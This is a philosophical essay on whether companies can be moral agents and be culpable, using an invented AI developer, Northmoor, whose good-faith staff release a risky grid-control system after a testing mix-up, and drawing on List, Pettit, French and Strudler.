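# Corporate moral agency and the culpability of AI companies whose employees act in good faith

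## The question and the distinctions it needs

Corporate moral agency is a company's capacity to judge its options as right or wrong and to act on those judgments. People assume it when they blame an oil company for a spill, and many legal systems let prosecutors charge a company with a crime. Philosophers disagree about whether this practice has any basis. Individualists hold that only human beings can bear moral responsibility. Collectivists hold that some organised groups can bear it too, sometimes even when no member does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces the debate through H. D. Lewis, who called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, Peter French, who defended it in the 1980s, and Christian List and Philip Pettit, who published a theory of group agents in 2011. A group agent is an organised collective that forms goals and judgments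 through its own procedures and acts on them.

The question is hard in cases like that of Northmoor, an invented company that sells an AI system for controlling equipment on electricity networks. Its staff sincerely believe the product will save lives by preventing blackouts. One team tests the system for dangerous behaviour and honestly reports what it finds, but it tests an earlier version than the one customers will receive. It records this in a document that the security team has no reason to open, so the security team assumes the testers examined the final version when it secures the system. A release committee reads both teams' summaries, asks sensible questions and approves the sale. The system now has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a failure that would cut off power to a whole region in winter and kill ten thousand people, most of whom never dealt with Northmoor. That averages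 ten deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody will die.

Nobody at Northmoor lied, cut corners or wished anyone harm. Is Northmoor itself culpable, meaning blameworthy, for exposing those people to the risk? Could it even be reckless, given that recklessness ordinarily requires awareness of the danger?

### Causing a harm, answering for it, and being culpable

Pettit distinguishes several meanings of "responsible." A storm is responsible for a blackout in the sense of having caused it. A parent is responsible for a window their child broke in the sense of having to answer and pay for it. A vandal who smashes a window for fun is responsible in a stronger sense, because he deserves blame.

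A party can be liable for a harm without being at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives parents as an example of vicarious liability, in which one party answers for what another did. The same entry describes the view of the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who places moral responsibility on the individuals who made, carried out or oversaw a company's policy, but would still make the company pay where victims need compensation. So if a court ordered Northmoor to pay after a blackout, the order would not show that Northmoor was to blame, and someone who thinks companies cannot be blamed could still accept it.

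Culpability does not always require harm. In a 1970 essay, Joel Feinberg imagined a group of people who all drink too much and then drive home. One of them hits somebody. Feinberg argued that only this driver is guilty of the injury, but said it does not follow that he is more at fault than the drivers who were lucky. Similarly, if Northmoor is culpable, it is culpable from the day of the sale, for imposing the risk, even though its system has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without a catastrophe.

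Responsibility can also be forward-looking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a matter of who should remedy a harm and prevent it from happening again. It need not involve blame. Northmoor is best placed to withdraw or repair its system, and would be even if its staff had made no mistakes.

"Liability" also has different meanings in law and moral philosophy. In law, a company is liable when a court can make it pay or impose a penalty. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. In philosophical writing on self-defence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) uses the term, a person is liable to a harm when he has no right against it in the circumstances, so inflicting it does not wrong him. For example, a would-be murderer is not wronged if his victim injures him to stay alive. By contrast, if an engineer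 diverts a runaway trolley towards a workman on a side-track to save five others, the engineer may be justified, but the harm overrides a right that the workman still has. Theorists disagree about whether moral liability requires culpability or something less.

A company can have either legal or moral liability without the other. Northmoor might break no statute and still have lost its moral claim against interference. It might also owe damages under a strict liability rule even though nobody would have been entitled to harm it beforehand.

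### The scale of fault

Culpability comes in degrees. American criminal lawyers mostly use the four grades in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. From the gravest down, with Northmoor's case altered to fit each:

- **Intention** (the Code's word is "purpose"): the result is what the person is consciously trying to bring about. Northmoor sells the system in order to black out the region.
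- **Knowledge**: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. Northmoor wants only the revenue, but knows that the blackout will come.
- **Recklessness**: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Northmoor knows of the danger and sells anyway, without a good enough reason.
- **Negligence**: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not. Northmoor never finds out, though it ought to have.

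The Code also requires a gross departure from the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person for recklessness and negligence, so an ordinary slip does not qualify. Taking a known risk is not always reckless either. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state provision modelled on the Code, gives the example of a surgeon, who may take a substantial risk for a proper purpose.

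Nobody could accuse the original Northmoor of intention or knowledge, so the remaining options are recklessness, negligence and no fault. Awareness of the risk separates recklessness from negligence. A reckless driver sees the children by the road and doesn't slow down, while a negligent driver hasn't looked. Northmoor's files contain information that would reveal the danger, but no human being there has consciously disregarded it. If only human awareness counts, Northmoor is at worst negligent.

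The Code provides that "person" includes a corporation where relevant, but it also defines an "act" as a bodily movement, and recklessness is a conscious state. A company has no body and, on most views, no consciousness, so a court must still decide whose movements and whose awareness count as the company's.

Many contemporary philosophers measure fault in another way, as Antill explains in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*. They locate an agent's culpability in how well the agent's reasoning, as revealed by the conduct, responds to reasons. Applied to a company, this approach would focus on procedures, such as the fact that nobody at Northmoor had the job of comparing the tested version with the one on sale. It would not settle the dispute, because an individualist will deny that a procedure is a kind of reasoning.

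### Excuse and justification

A person accused of doing something bad can defend himself by justifying the act or by excusing it. J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) drew this distinction in a form that philosophers still use. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. If you drop a tea-tray because a quarrel was about to break out, you have a justification, but if you drop it because of a wasp, you have an excuse. Austin also observed that few excuses clear a person completely. Someone who breaks a dish and pleads clumsiness, for example, accepts a milder criticism in place of a harsher one.

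Both defences bear on blame, unlike some other ways of escaping a penalty. Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* contrasts them with diplomatic immunity, which keeps a diplomat out of court without showing that he is blameless. A company that avoids a lawsuit because the claimant sued too late is in much the same position.

Northmoor's defenders might offer a justification, that the blackouts its system prevents outweigh the one it might cause. They might instead offer an excuse, that nobody noticed the mismatch between the two versions. The two defenses are hard to combine, because a company that did not know about a risk cannot take credit for having weighed it, even if running the risk turns out to have been right.

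An excuse also applies only to the party who has it. The security team's ignorance excuses the team, but it excuses Northmoor only if Northmoor was ignorant too. If Northmoor is an agent distinct from its staff, the team's ignorance doesn't by itself establish that. An individualist will reply that there is no party beyond the staff to excuse.

### Good faith and reasonable belief

Good faith means sincerely believing that one's work is right, but a sincere belief can still be unreasonable. The standard example comes from the Victorian mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. A shipowner has doubts about an old vessel, talks himself out of them and sends it to sea, where it sinks with the people aboard. Clifford grants that the man sincerely believed in his ship, but finds him guilty of the deaths because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him" (reprinted in The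 Marginalian, 2017). Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as much in the wrong if the ship had returned safely, though no one would have found out.

A second shipowner might instead hire a competent surveyor, receive a clean report and have no means of telling that the surveyor forged it. He is as sincere as Clifford's shipowner, and his ship is just as rotten, but they differ in how they came by their beliefs. The *Model Penal Code* captures this difference by defining a reasonable belief as one that the person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding.

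Sincerity still affects the grade of fault. Under the Code, awareness that a fact is highly probable counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes the opposite. An honest mistake is a defence where it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An honest belief that a product is safe can therefore defeat a charge that depends on knowledge, and often one that depends on recklessness, but not by itself one that depends on negligence. Clifford's shipowner is a harder case because he was once aware of the danger and worked to stop being aware of it, so "merely careless" seems too kind a description.

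Northmoor's staff resemble the second shipowner more than the first. The security team's assumption was reasonable given the information it had, and the release committee reasonably relied on both teams. But it would have been unreasonable for a single person who had read both documents to keep believing the system was safe. Collectivists and individualists disagree in large part about whether the company is in that person's position.

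### The company, its members and the crowd

Blame for something a group did can attach to the group itself or to the people in it. When three people rob a bank together, they share responsibility. Each is to blame for their part, and no further blame falls on the gang. Collective responsibility, in the sense at issue with Northmoor, belongs to the group itself. In Feinberg's example, a philosophy department promises to supervise a student's dissertation, but the two professors who agreed to do it leave, and no remaining member is willing to read the dissertation. The department has broken its promise, although it would be odd to accuse any one of the remaining professors of breaking a promise.

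A department can be in this position because its structure outlasts its members. French distinguished the aggregate, a collection of people, from the conglomerate, an organisation whose identity is more than a list of its members. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, illustrates the aggregate with a stampede in a town centre. Pedestrians converge in a way no one could have foreseen and people are injured, although neither the pedestrians nor the authorities have done anything wrong. The pedestrians have no collective goals and make no collective decisions, so there is no group to blame, and List thinks the case is no different from a natural disaster in terms of responsibility.

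In 1970, Virginia Held set out the logical difference between a random collection of people and an organised group. A random collection of three people is just those three, so if the collection is to blame, each of them seems to be too. A description of an organised group must also include how its members make decisions, so blame for the group does not pass to each member in the same way. Held still thought a random collection could be responsible for failing to organise itself into a group that could act, as when three passers-by find an injured man trapped in a collapsed building and do not organise themselves to help him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that blame in such a case divides entirely among the three individuals, leaving none for the collection itself. For so few people, the objection seems right.

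Northmoor is an organised group, with teams, files and a release committee. An industry of competing AI companies is closer to a crowd because it has no common procedure for making decisions, so a conclusion about one company would not carry over to the industry.

Blaming an organisation does not settle whether particular members also deserve blame, as French warned in a passage quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Collective Responsibility*. Each member has to be judged individually.

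### What turns on the answer

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards throughout. Yet List, drawing on Pettit, recounts that nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The company's sloppiness had no legal weight without a guilty individual, so the deaths were in effect treated like those from a natural disaster. A responsibility shortfall is the difference between the blame a harm seems to warrant and the blame that individuals can fairly bear.

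The case for corporate culpability has to come from what companies are and how they work. List, although a collectivist, denies that companies must be able to fill shortfalls just because shortfalls are bad. Perhaps some harms leave blame unassigned, and wanting to find a culprit doesn't show that one exists. He credits Hein Duijf with a more careful version of the argument, on which a shortfall is a sign that something in our theory of responsibility needs revising. We could revise the theory by recognising companies as responsible agents, but we could also judge individuals more strictly or deny that anything was missing.

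Because every Northmoor employee has an excuse, the answer determines whether any party is culpable. If the company is culpable, a fine on its assets or a restriction on its licence penalises the party at fault. If it is not, the fine might still be sensible policy, as a deterrent or a source of compensation, but Northmoor would not deserve it. If one executive turned out to have read both documents and kept quiet, that person would be to blame, but whether the company was also culpable would remain a separate question.

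## Whether a company is an agent in its own right

Northmoor can be culpable in its own right only if it is an agent, meaning something that acts on its own goals and judgments. If it is not, only its staff could be to blame. Agency is not sufficient for culpability, because a fox is also an agent and nobody thinks foxes are culpable. Whether a company has the moral capacities that a fox lacks is a separate question.

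### French's decision structure

In an influential 1979 account of corporate action, Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. An organisation chart sets out the posts in the company and who answers to whom. Recognition rules determine which decisions count as the company's, partly by procedure (who has to vote or sign) and partly by the company's basic policies. French held that when an employee follows the procedures and carries out company policy, we can correctly describe what she does as the company's act, done for the company's reasons.

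Suppose Northmoor's organization chart names three people as its release committee, and its rules let a majority of that committee decide whether a product goes on sale. When the three vote to approve a product, Northmoor has decided to sell it. A vote by the same three people over lunch on where to go sailing would not be a decision by Northmoor. Northmoor's reason for selling is the policy under which the committee approved the sale, such as preventing blackouts, even if one member wanted her bonus and another wanted to get home.

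A chart alone is not enough for this, so French needs to add that people actually work by the structure it describes. If Northmoor's engineers really settle releases among themselves and the committee signs whatever they send, the chart describes the wrong structure. The philosopher Alan Strudler, who rejects corporate moral agency, points out that he could write a chart that gives posts to a few strangers, add a policy that lets him paint graffiti on a city hall, and then paint it without the strangers having any part in it.

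Pettit (2023), in *Five Elements of Group Agency*, supplies such a condition. The members of a group agent must acquiesce in it, which means they knowingly play the parts the organisation gives them and accept that others will play theirs. They need not do so willingly. Someone who takes a job at Northmoor to avoid starving still acquiesces, and so does someone who poorly understands how the company works. Strudler's strangers do not acquiesce, because they have never heard of the chart.

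### The functional test

French's account is better at sorting the company's acts from other people's than at showing that a company is the kind of thing that can act. List and Pettit start further back, with a definition of agency that does not mention groups. A definition written specially for groups would be ad hoc, List explains, and would leave open what people, companies and robots have in common. He requires three things of an agent:

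- **Representation**: it has states that encode how things are, and these serve as its beliefs.
- **Motivation**: it has states that encode how it would like things to be, and these serve as its goals.
- **Action**: it responds to information and acts on its surroundings, in pursuit of the goals and in line with the beliefs.

The test is functional because it concerns what the states do, not what they are made of. Pettit's example is a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It scans a table top, registers which bottles are on their sides, and adjusts its wheels and grip to each one's size and position. List accepts that even a thermostat passes, since it registers the current temperature, aims at a target temperature and switches the heating accordingly. He places agents on a spectrum from very simple to very complex, so passing the test does not show that a system is complex.

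Pettit's standard is slightly stricter because it requires flexibility. A sunflower that turns with the sun does not count as an agent, because it copes with only one kind of change. A group of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child does not count either. They act together and share a purpose, but they have no procedure for making new plans as a group, so there is no fact about what the group would have done if the child had been stuck on a cliff. A company has such procedures. If one of Northmoor's suppliers goes bankrupt, the purchasing department finds another, and if sales fall, the board revises the budget. Northmoor would still do these things after all its present staff had retired.

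### A committee that approves what every member opposes

A sceptic can reply that a company's beliefs are only its members' beliefs. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view in 1975, calling talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes "plainly metaphorical" in a passage that List quotes. He thought that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it.

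The best-known reply comes from a puzzle that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can arise in any group that judges connected questions. Northmoor's release committee, for example, might have three members and a company rule that allows a release if and only if three conditions are met: the system is below a set danger threshold, its safeguards hold, and the monitoring that would catch a failure works. Suppose the members disagree as follows.

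| | Below the danger threshold? | Safeguards hold? | Monitoring works? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head of security | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of operations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member opposes release because of one objection, and none has reasoned badly, but no two members share an objection. If the committee votes on the three conditions and follows the results, it releases a system that every member thinks it should withhold. If it votes directly on release, it refuses, even though it has found by two votes to one that each condition is met. It could not then use its own findings to explain the refusal to the board. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' opinions on every question or keep its own opinions consistent, but it cannot count on doing both.

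The votes can be months apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises a tax cut in January and more defence spending in June, each time by a majority, and in September must decide whether to cut other spending. Northmoor might likewise approve the danger rating in spring and the safeguards in summer, then find in autumn that a favourable vote on monitoring would commit it to a release that nobody wants.

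If the committee votes on the conditions, Northmoor has judged that the system is fit for release, though no one who works there thinks it is. Quinton's translation, that all or most members think so, is therefore false. He could instead treat Northmoor's judgment as shorthand for the fact that the members accept a certain procedure and that their votes, put through it, came out in favour. This is still a statement about individuals, and the example does not refute it. But anyone who adopts it must concede that polling the staff is not a reliable way to find out what a company has concluded.

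### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge a set of connected propositions. The set includes two separate claims, P and Q, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. Each person's own judgments are complete (she accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows, within the set, from what she accepts). The group wants a procedure that turns everyone's judgments into a single set for the group, under three conditions:

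- **Universal domain**: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity**: it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity**: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee the group a set of judgments that is itself complete, consistent and deductively closed.

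An example with three people shows why. One accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Two people therefore accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Under anonymity it does not matter which two, and under systematicity the group must treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "not both", so completeness requires it to accept that P and Q are both true, which implies P, a proposition it has rejected.

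The argument does not depend on majority voting, so changing the voting threshold does not help. It also extends to larger groups, because adding members in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who accepts neither, keeps the three levels of support equal. In a group with an even number of people, half can accept "both" while the other half accepts "not both", and the procedure then has to accept or reject these two positions together.

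A group can escape only by giving something up. List and Pettit describe four workable ways to do so, and each would affect the release committee differently.

Northmoor could drop anonymity and let the chief executive decide, in which case the committee's view would be hers. It could instead give up universal domain and hope that discussion brings the members' views closer together. Majority voting gives consistent results when an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The release committee cannot form such a line, because each member is the only dissenter on one question and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

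The committee could also give up completeness by requiring a larger majority. With *k* propositions, a group is sure to be consistent if it accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The committee has four propositions, counting the release itself, so it would need more than three quarters of its three members, which means all of them. It would refuse the release unanimously and have no view about danger, safeguards or monitoring. Finally, it could give up systematicity and let the answers to some questions settle others, as it does when it votes only on the conditions. Pettit also suggests a less mechanical version, in which the members vote on each question in turn and, whenever a result clashes with earlier ones, discuss which vote to give up.

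The theorem shows that a group with consistent views on everything cannot always take its view on each question from its members' views on that question. It does not show that the group's views are independent of its members, since anyone who has the nine votes in the table and knows the procedure can work out that the committee will approve. List and Pettit accept this in *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2010), where they hold that a group's judgments depend on its members' judgments taken as a set, and that there is nothing mysterious about group agency. A critique, *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), argues that this kind of dependence does not imply that facts about groups do not readily reduce to facts about individuals. The critique seems right, at least about the release committee.

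Members can also vote tactically. The head of testing thinks the safeguards hold, but if she sees how the others will vote, she can vote that they don't. The committee then finds by two votes to one that the safeguards don't hold, and the release doesn't go ahead, as everyone wanted. If people usually behave like this, the committee's official findings reflect its members' tactics more than any judgment of its own.

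The committee example shows that two companies whose staff hold identical opinions can act in opposite ways because their procedures differ, so an explanation of what either company did has to mention its procedure. The theorem does not prove that companies have minds, however. Voting is also only one way that a company's position can differ from the opinions of everyone in it. In the original Northmoor case nobody outvoted anyone, and the mistake arose because one team's work did not reach another.

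### The argument from explanation

List's main argument that group agents are real does not depend on the theorem. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. We have to treat certain organised collectives as agents in order to explain their behaviour.
2. If we have to attribute a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.
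3. So we have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are agents.

List supports the second premise with an analogy to physics. People believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain events without them, and they would need a special reason to hold social science to a stricter standard. The justification is provisional because a better theory might not need the property.

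The first premise is that social scientists already explain the behaviour of some organisations by treating them as agents. Economists model a firm as an agent that maximises profit given its beliefs about the market, and theorists of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List admits that these models are somewhat simplistic. Still, the approach helps explain what firms and states do but not what a crowd of pedestrians does, as one would expect if firms and states were agents and crowds were not. It also works when an organisation's members disagree, as long as its overall behaviour makes sense only as an agent's.

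The weak point in the argument for corporate agency is the claim that we *have* to treat companies as agents to explain what they do. *Groups as Fictional Agents* (Moen 2023) argues from parsimony that if we can explain what a group does by describing the individuals in it, we should not count the group as another agent. Calling a company an agent might then be a convenient fiction, like saying that a chess computer "wants" its opponent's queen.

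A customer who negotiates with Northmoor every year has learned that the company will lower its price near the end of the quarter to meet its sales target, and she is right even in years when the entire sales team is new. An individual-level explanation that listed the salespeople's beliefs and desires would be different each year and would not explain why the behaviour stays the same. An individualist can correctly reply that the target stays the same because individuals keep enforcing it. But the individualist then has to describe those individuals as sales managers who answer to a finance director under a bonus scheme, and that description contains most of what List means by a group agent.

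Whether we call a company an agent or a useful fiction hardly matters for predicting prices, but it matters for culpability because a fiction cannot deserve blame. List's argument puts the burden of proof on those who think a company only seems to act, but it doesn't make their position untenable.

### The firm as a web of contracts

Many economists instead see the firm as a web of contracts among employees, investors, suppliers and customers. This is one of a family of views that treat a corporation as nothing more than an aggregation of individuals. *Social Ontology of the Modern Corporation* (Veldman and Willmott, 2022) traces the prominence of these views to the 1970s. On the economists' view, "Northmoor sold the system" is shorthand for many agreements, and looking for an agent behind them would be as odd as looking for one behind the London property market.

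The picture is right that a company consists only of people and the arrangements between them, and List and Pettit agree. But this does not settle whether a company is an agent, since people consist of cells and are still agents. Northmoor's contracts set up procedures for forming views and acting on them, which the property market lacks. An employment contract obliges the employee to follow reasonable instructions within her job, rather than listing her tasks in advance, and the company's decision-making supplies those instructions. Her contract is also with Northmoor rather than with each of her colleagues, so it survives when they leave.

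Economists do not consistently avoid corporate agents in any case. The profit-maximising firm in their models is one of List's chief examples.

### Strudler's objection

Strudler grants that group agents exist but denies that a large corporation is one. His main example is Volkswagen, where engineers directed by managers fitted diesel cars with devices that detected emissions tests and disguised how much the cars polluted. Most of the workforce knew nothing about it. People who installed windscreens or served lunch in the canteen had not been consulted and had taken the job for the pay. Strudler compares them to the captive crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. If the pirates agree to turn south while the crew are scrubbing the deck, the pirates turn the ship, not the whole group on board. A big company may contain several small group agents, perhaps one in research and another in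 accounting, but he finds nothing that unites the whole workforce into one agent.

Strudler also doubts that anyone can say where the corporate agent stops. Suppose Volkswagen employs a man to trim its trees, then dismisses him and hires him back as a contractor to trim the same trees under the same directions. If employment made him part of the corporate agent, he has left it without any change in what he does. Pettit's appeal to acquiescence does not mark the boundary either, since the contractor also knowingly goes along with the company's arrangements. If defenders of corporate agency say instead that the agent consists of the managers alone, Strudler replies that blaming the company adds nothing to blaming the managers.

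This is a powerful objection to the view that a company's agency rests on its workers' shared commitment, but the functional test does not require such commitment. The test applies to the organisation as a whole, which can form judgments and act on them even if most of its people have no say or interest in them. The test also does not require a sharp boundary around the organisation, just as we can decide whether a woman is an agent without first deciding whether the bacteria in her gut are part of her.

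Whether the charge of redundancy holds depends on the example. At Volkswagen, a limited group knew what it was doing and hid it from the rest, so an account of that group covers most of what went wrong. Northmoor had no such group. Its testers and security engineers are not managers, yet their reports determined what the company took to be true, and the release committee based its decision on both teams' reports. An account of the managers alone would miss the mistake, which lay in the gap between the two teams. Strudler is right that some corporate wrongs are the wrongs of a faction, but that has to be shown case by case.

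### Which part of an AI developer is the agent

Suppose Northmoor grows into a large AI developer. A charitable foundation owns it and appoints its board, a permanent safety committee reviews releases, and an operating company employs the staff and sells the systems. Any one or more of these bodies might be an agent.

A company's legal form does not reliably show whether it is an agent. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (2025), a paper on company law, distinguishes the organisation, a social entity with its own structure, from the company as a legal vehicle that exists because of a statute. A shell company with no staff and no decisions to make is a legal person but fails the functional test. The foundation and the operating company are two legal persons, but they may make up only one agent if the same few people run both and never treat the two entities' interests as separate.

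The foundation counts as a separate agent if its trustees form their own view of how the business is doing and are prepared to act on it, for instance by replacing directors. If they only meet once a year to approve the accounts, they show little sign of agency. The board has wider powers, since it sets strategy, supervises the chief executive and can change course as circumstances require. A board that debates and sometimes overrules her is a clear case of a small group agent. One that always does as she asks is closer to a model that Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, in which a single spokesperson decides what the group thinks and wants. Pettit concedes that we might describe such a group as one individual whose power other people have extended.

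Whether the safety committee is an agent depends mainly on the details of its powers. If it can order new tests, revise its standards and stop a release, it has judgments, a goal and the means to act. A committee that fills in a form when asked, and whose advice the company can ignore, supplies information for someone else's decision. Even the stronger committee can only permit or prevent a sale, which the operating company makes.

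The operating company most clearly qualifies as an agent. It keeps records and forecasts, has targets for revenue and safety, and adapts what it does to both. It is weakest on coherence, because it can hold one team's finding and another team's contrary assumption at the same time. But an agent need not be perfect, since Pettit's robot is still an agent if bad lighting sometimes makes it misjudge where a bottle is. A company would fail to be an agent only if its departments pursued separate aims and nothing regularly brought their work together. Northmoor has a release committee to bring that work together, although that arrangement failed on this occasion.

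One agent can also contain another. List imagines a person in whom a separate system that is itself an agent does the work of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. He argues that it is still the whole person who crosses the street. By the same reasoning, the sale can be the operating company's act even if the safety committee is also an agent. Whether the sale is attributed to the company or the committee matters because the committee saw only the two teams' summaries, while the operating company's files contain the testers' note that they had examined an earlier version.

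## Whether a company can be morally responsible

A company can be blamed only if it can ask whether it ought to do what it is about to do, which a fox cannot. Pettit's 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated* gives three conditions. The agent must face a choice between options that differ in value (value relevance), be able to judge which option is better (value judgment), and have the control to choose as it judges (value sensitivity). In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit compares conditions of this kind with the traditional catechism's grave matter, full knowledge and full consent.

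List requires moral agency, relevant information and free choice for responsibility, and he treats the three together as sufficient. His conditions largely overlap with Pettit's but are divided differently.

| Pettit's condition | Where it falls in List's scheme | What would meet it at Northmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Value relevance | Free choice, which includes having real alternatives | The release committee can approve the system, delay it or cancel it |
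| Value judgment | Moral agency (the capacity to judge right and wrong) and relevant information | Staff can put a danger to the public on the agenda, and a procedure turns the discussion into a company finding |
| Value sensitivity | Moral agency (the capacity to follow one's judgments) and free choice, which includes control | A finding of unacceptable danger stops the sale |

Value relevance is easy to meet, since a company fails it only when it has no real alternative. List thinks the information requirement is not hard to meet either, because a company can learn the likely effects of its actions at least as well as a person can. He requires only reasonable access to the information, so a company cannot avoid responsibility simply by leaving a report unread.

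A company might still plead that it cannot make moral judgments. Northmoor might say this if, for example, its release form had boxes for price, delivery date and legal clearance, but none for danger to the public. Pettit replies that a company contradicts itself if it announces that it cannot judge whether selling toxic food is wrong, because it needs the concept of wrongness to make the announcement. This does not settle the matter, because the press officer who drafts the announcement has the concept, and the dispute is about whether Northmoor therefore has it too.

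Pettit has a better reply to a company that admits it can see what is wrong but says it lacks the means to police its staff. Such a company usually has the money and authority to create those means. He argues that if it can give itself the capacity, it already has the capacity, though it may need time and can use that as an excuse the first time or two. This stretches the word "capacity," since a man who could learn to swim cannot yet swim. But we can blame him for taking a job as a lifeguard without learning, and in the same way we could blame Northmoor for selling dangerous systems without adding a box to its form.

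### Policies that guide and policies that record

Some AI companies publish judgments about the dangers of their own products. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that should accompany them. In a release review, a company can then compare a new model with its policy. The policy and the review let the company judge its options, but value sensitivity also requires that it can act on that judgment.

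Pettit's account of how agents speak for themselves helps explain what such a policy commits a company to. Someone who says "I'll be there" is making up her mind, not predicting her own behaviour as a stranger might. If she then stays at home, she can say that she changed her mind, but not that she misread her own intentions. Pettit calls this an avowal. A promise also rules out the excuse of a changed mind. Companies avow and promise through spokespeople whose words the other members undertake to honour. If Northmoor publishes a rule against selling systems above a certain danger threshold and then sells one, it cannot say that it was mistaken about its own intentions. It can say that it changed its mind, and a clause that lets it revise the rule at any time keeps that excuse open.

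A public rule gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but the company may not use the rule to decide anything. To find out, we have to ask whether the decision would have been different if the review had gone the other way. Suppose Northmoor's committee has reviewed forty systems and approved them all. This might mean that Northmoor builds only safe systems, or that the committee approves whatever it sees. It would be more informative to learn that a bad review once delayed a profitable launch, or that Northmoor raised its danger threshold the week after a system exceeded it. *Corporate Sincerity*, a paper on when companies deserve moral credit, proposes a similar standard: a company is sincere when the values it expresses actually guide what it says or does. (*Corporate Sincerity* applies this to companies that critics accuse of washing their reputations.)

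A policy can also guide some decisions and not others. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) imagine a chemical manufacturer, Acme, that wants to be profitable first and environmentally responsible second. They would expect Acme to weaken its environmental commitment if keeping it became extremely expensive. The commitment is still real, because it affects how Acme makes its products the rest of the time. An AI company's safety policy may work the same way, leading the company to accept a week's delay for safety but not a year's.

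A company that ignores its own reviews can still be blamed. The conditions for moral responsibility concern what an agent is able to do, and a company that ignores its reviews may still be able to act on them, just as a person who regularly ignores her conscience still has one. If Northmoor could have acted on a bad review and chose not to, it is a better candidate for blame than a company that never carried out a review.

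### Who controls what a company does

A company acts only through people, and Pettit considers an argument that this leaves it with no control of its own:

1. Whatever a company does, individual people do.
2. Those people control what they do, including what they do for the company.
3. A company and an individual cannot both control the same act.

It follows that a company never controls what it does, so it cannot meet the condition of value sensitivity.

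Pettit rejects the third premise. He imagines a closed flask of water that boils until the glass breaks. One molecule hits a weak spot and sets off the break, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Both the boiling and the molecule explain the break, and the two explanations do not compete. In Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs" for the break and the molecule implements it. Similarly, Northmoor's approval of a sale programs for the sale, and a clerk implements it by sending out the contract. If she were off sick, a colleague would send it instead.

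The flask example shows that causes can operate at two levels at once, but not that the higher-level cause amounts to control. We do not blame boiling water, because it cannot respond to reasons. Northmoor's approval, by contrast, is a judgment based on evidence, and different evidence could have changed it. List adds a useful further test, that an agent has control only if its own attitudes make the difference to what it does. If Northmoor's sales director would have shipped the system whatever the committee decided, the committee's approval made no difference and he was in control.

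In the original case the committee's decision did settle whether the sale went ahead, so Northmoor passes both tests for the sale. The mistake about the two versions is harder to judge, because nobody decided not to compare them. Pettit holds that a company allows or programs for a failure when its procedures make the failure possible or probable. "Possible" is too weak, since almost every procedure leaves some failure possible. But Northmoor's procedures made this mistake probable. Other careful people in the same jobs would probably have made it too, just as another molecule would have broken the glass.

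Pettit thinks an agent can be blamed for something it never decided. Suppose a person who can respond to a moral reason fails to do so, and the ultimate cause is a chance misfire in his brain. Pettit says we should still insist that he could have done otherwise, unless he has a recognised excuse, because the practice of blaming people exists to make such failures less likely. The Northmoor security team's failure to open the document may be the corporate equivalent of such a misfire.

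Individualists can reply that a company's members, unlike molecules and neurons, are agents with control of their own. Björnsson and Hess answer that this does not matter as long as the company's own commitments largely shape what the members contribute. They describe a board whose members all care about the environment but vote for a harmful plan because their subordinates had already dropped the cleaner options. Which options reach the board depends on how that company works, and the directors may never learn what was dropped.

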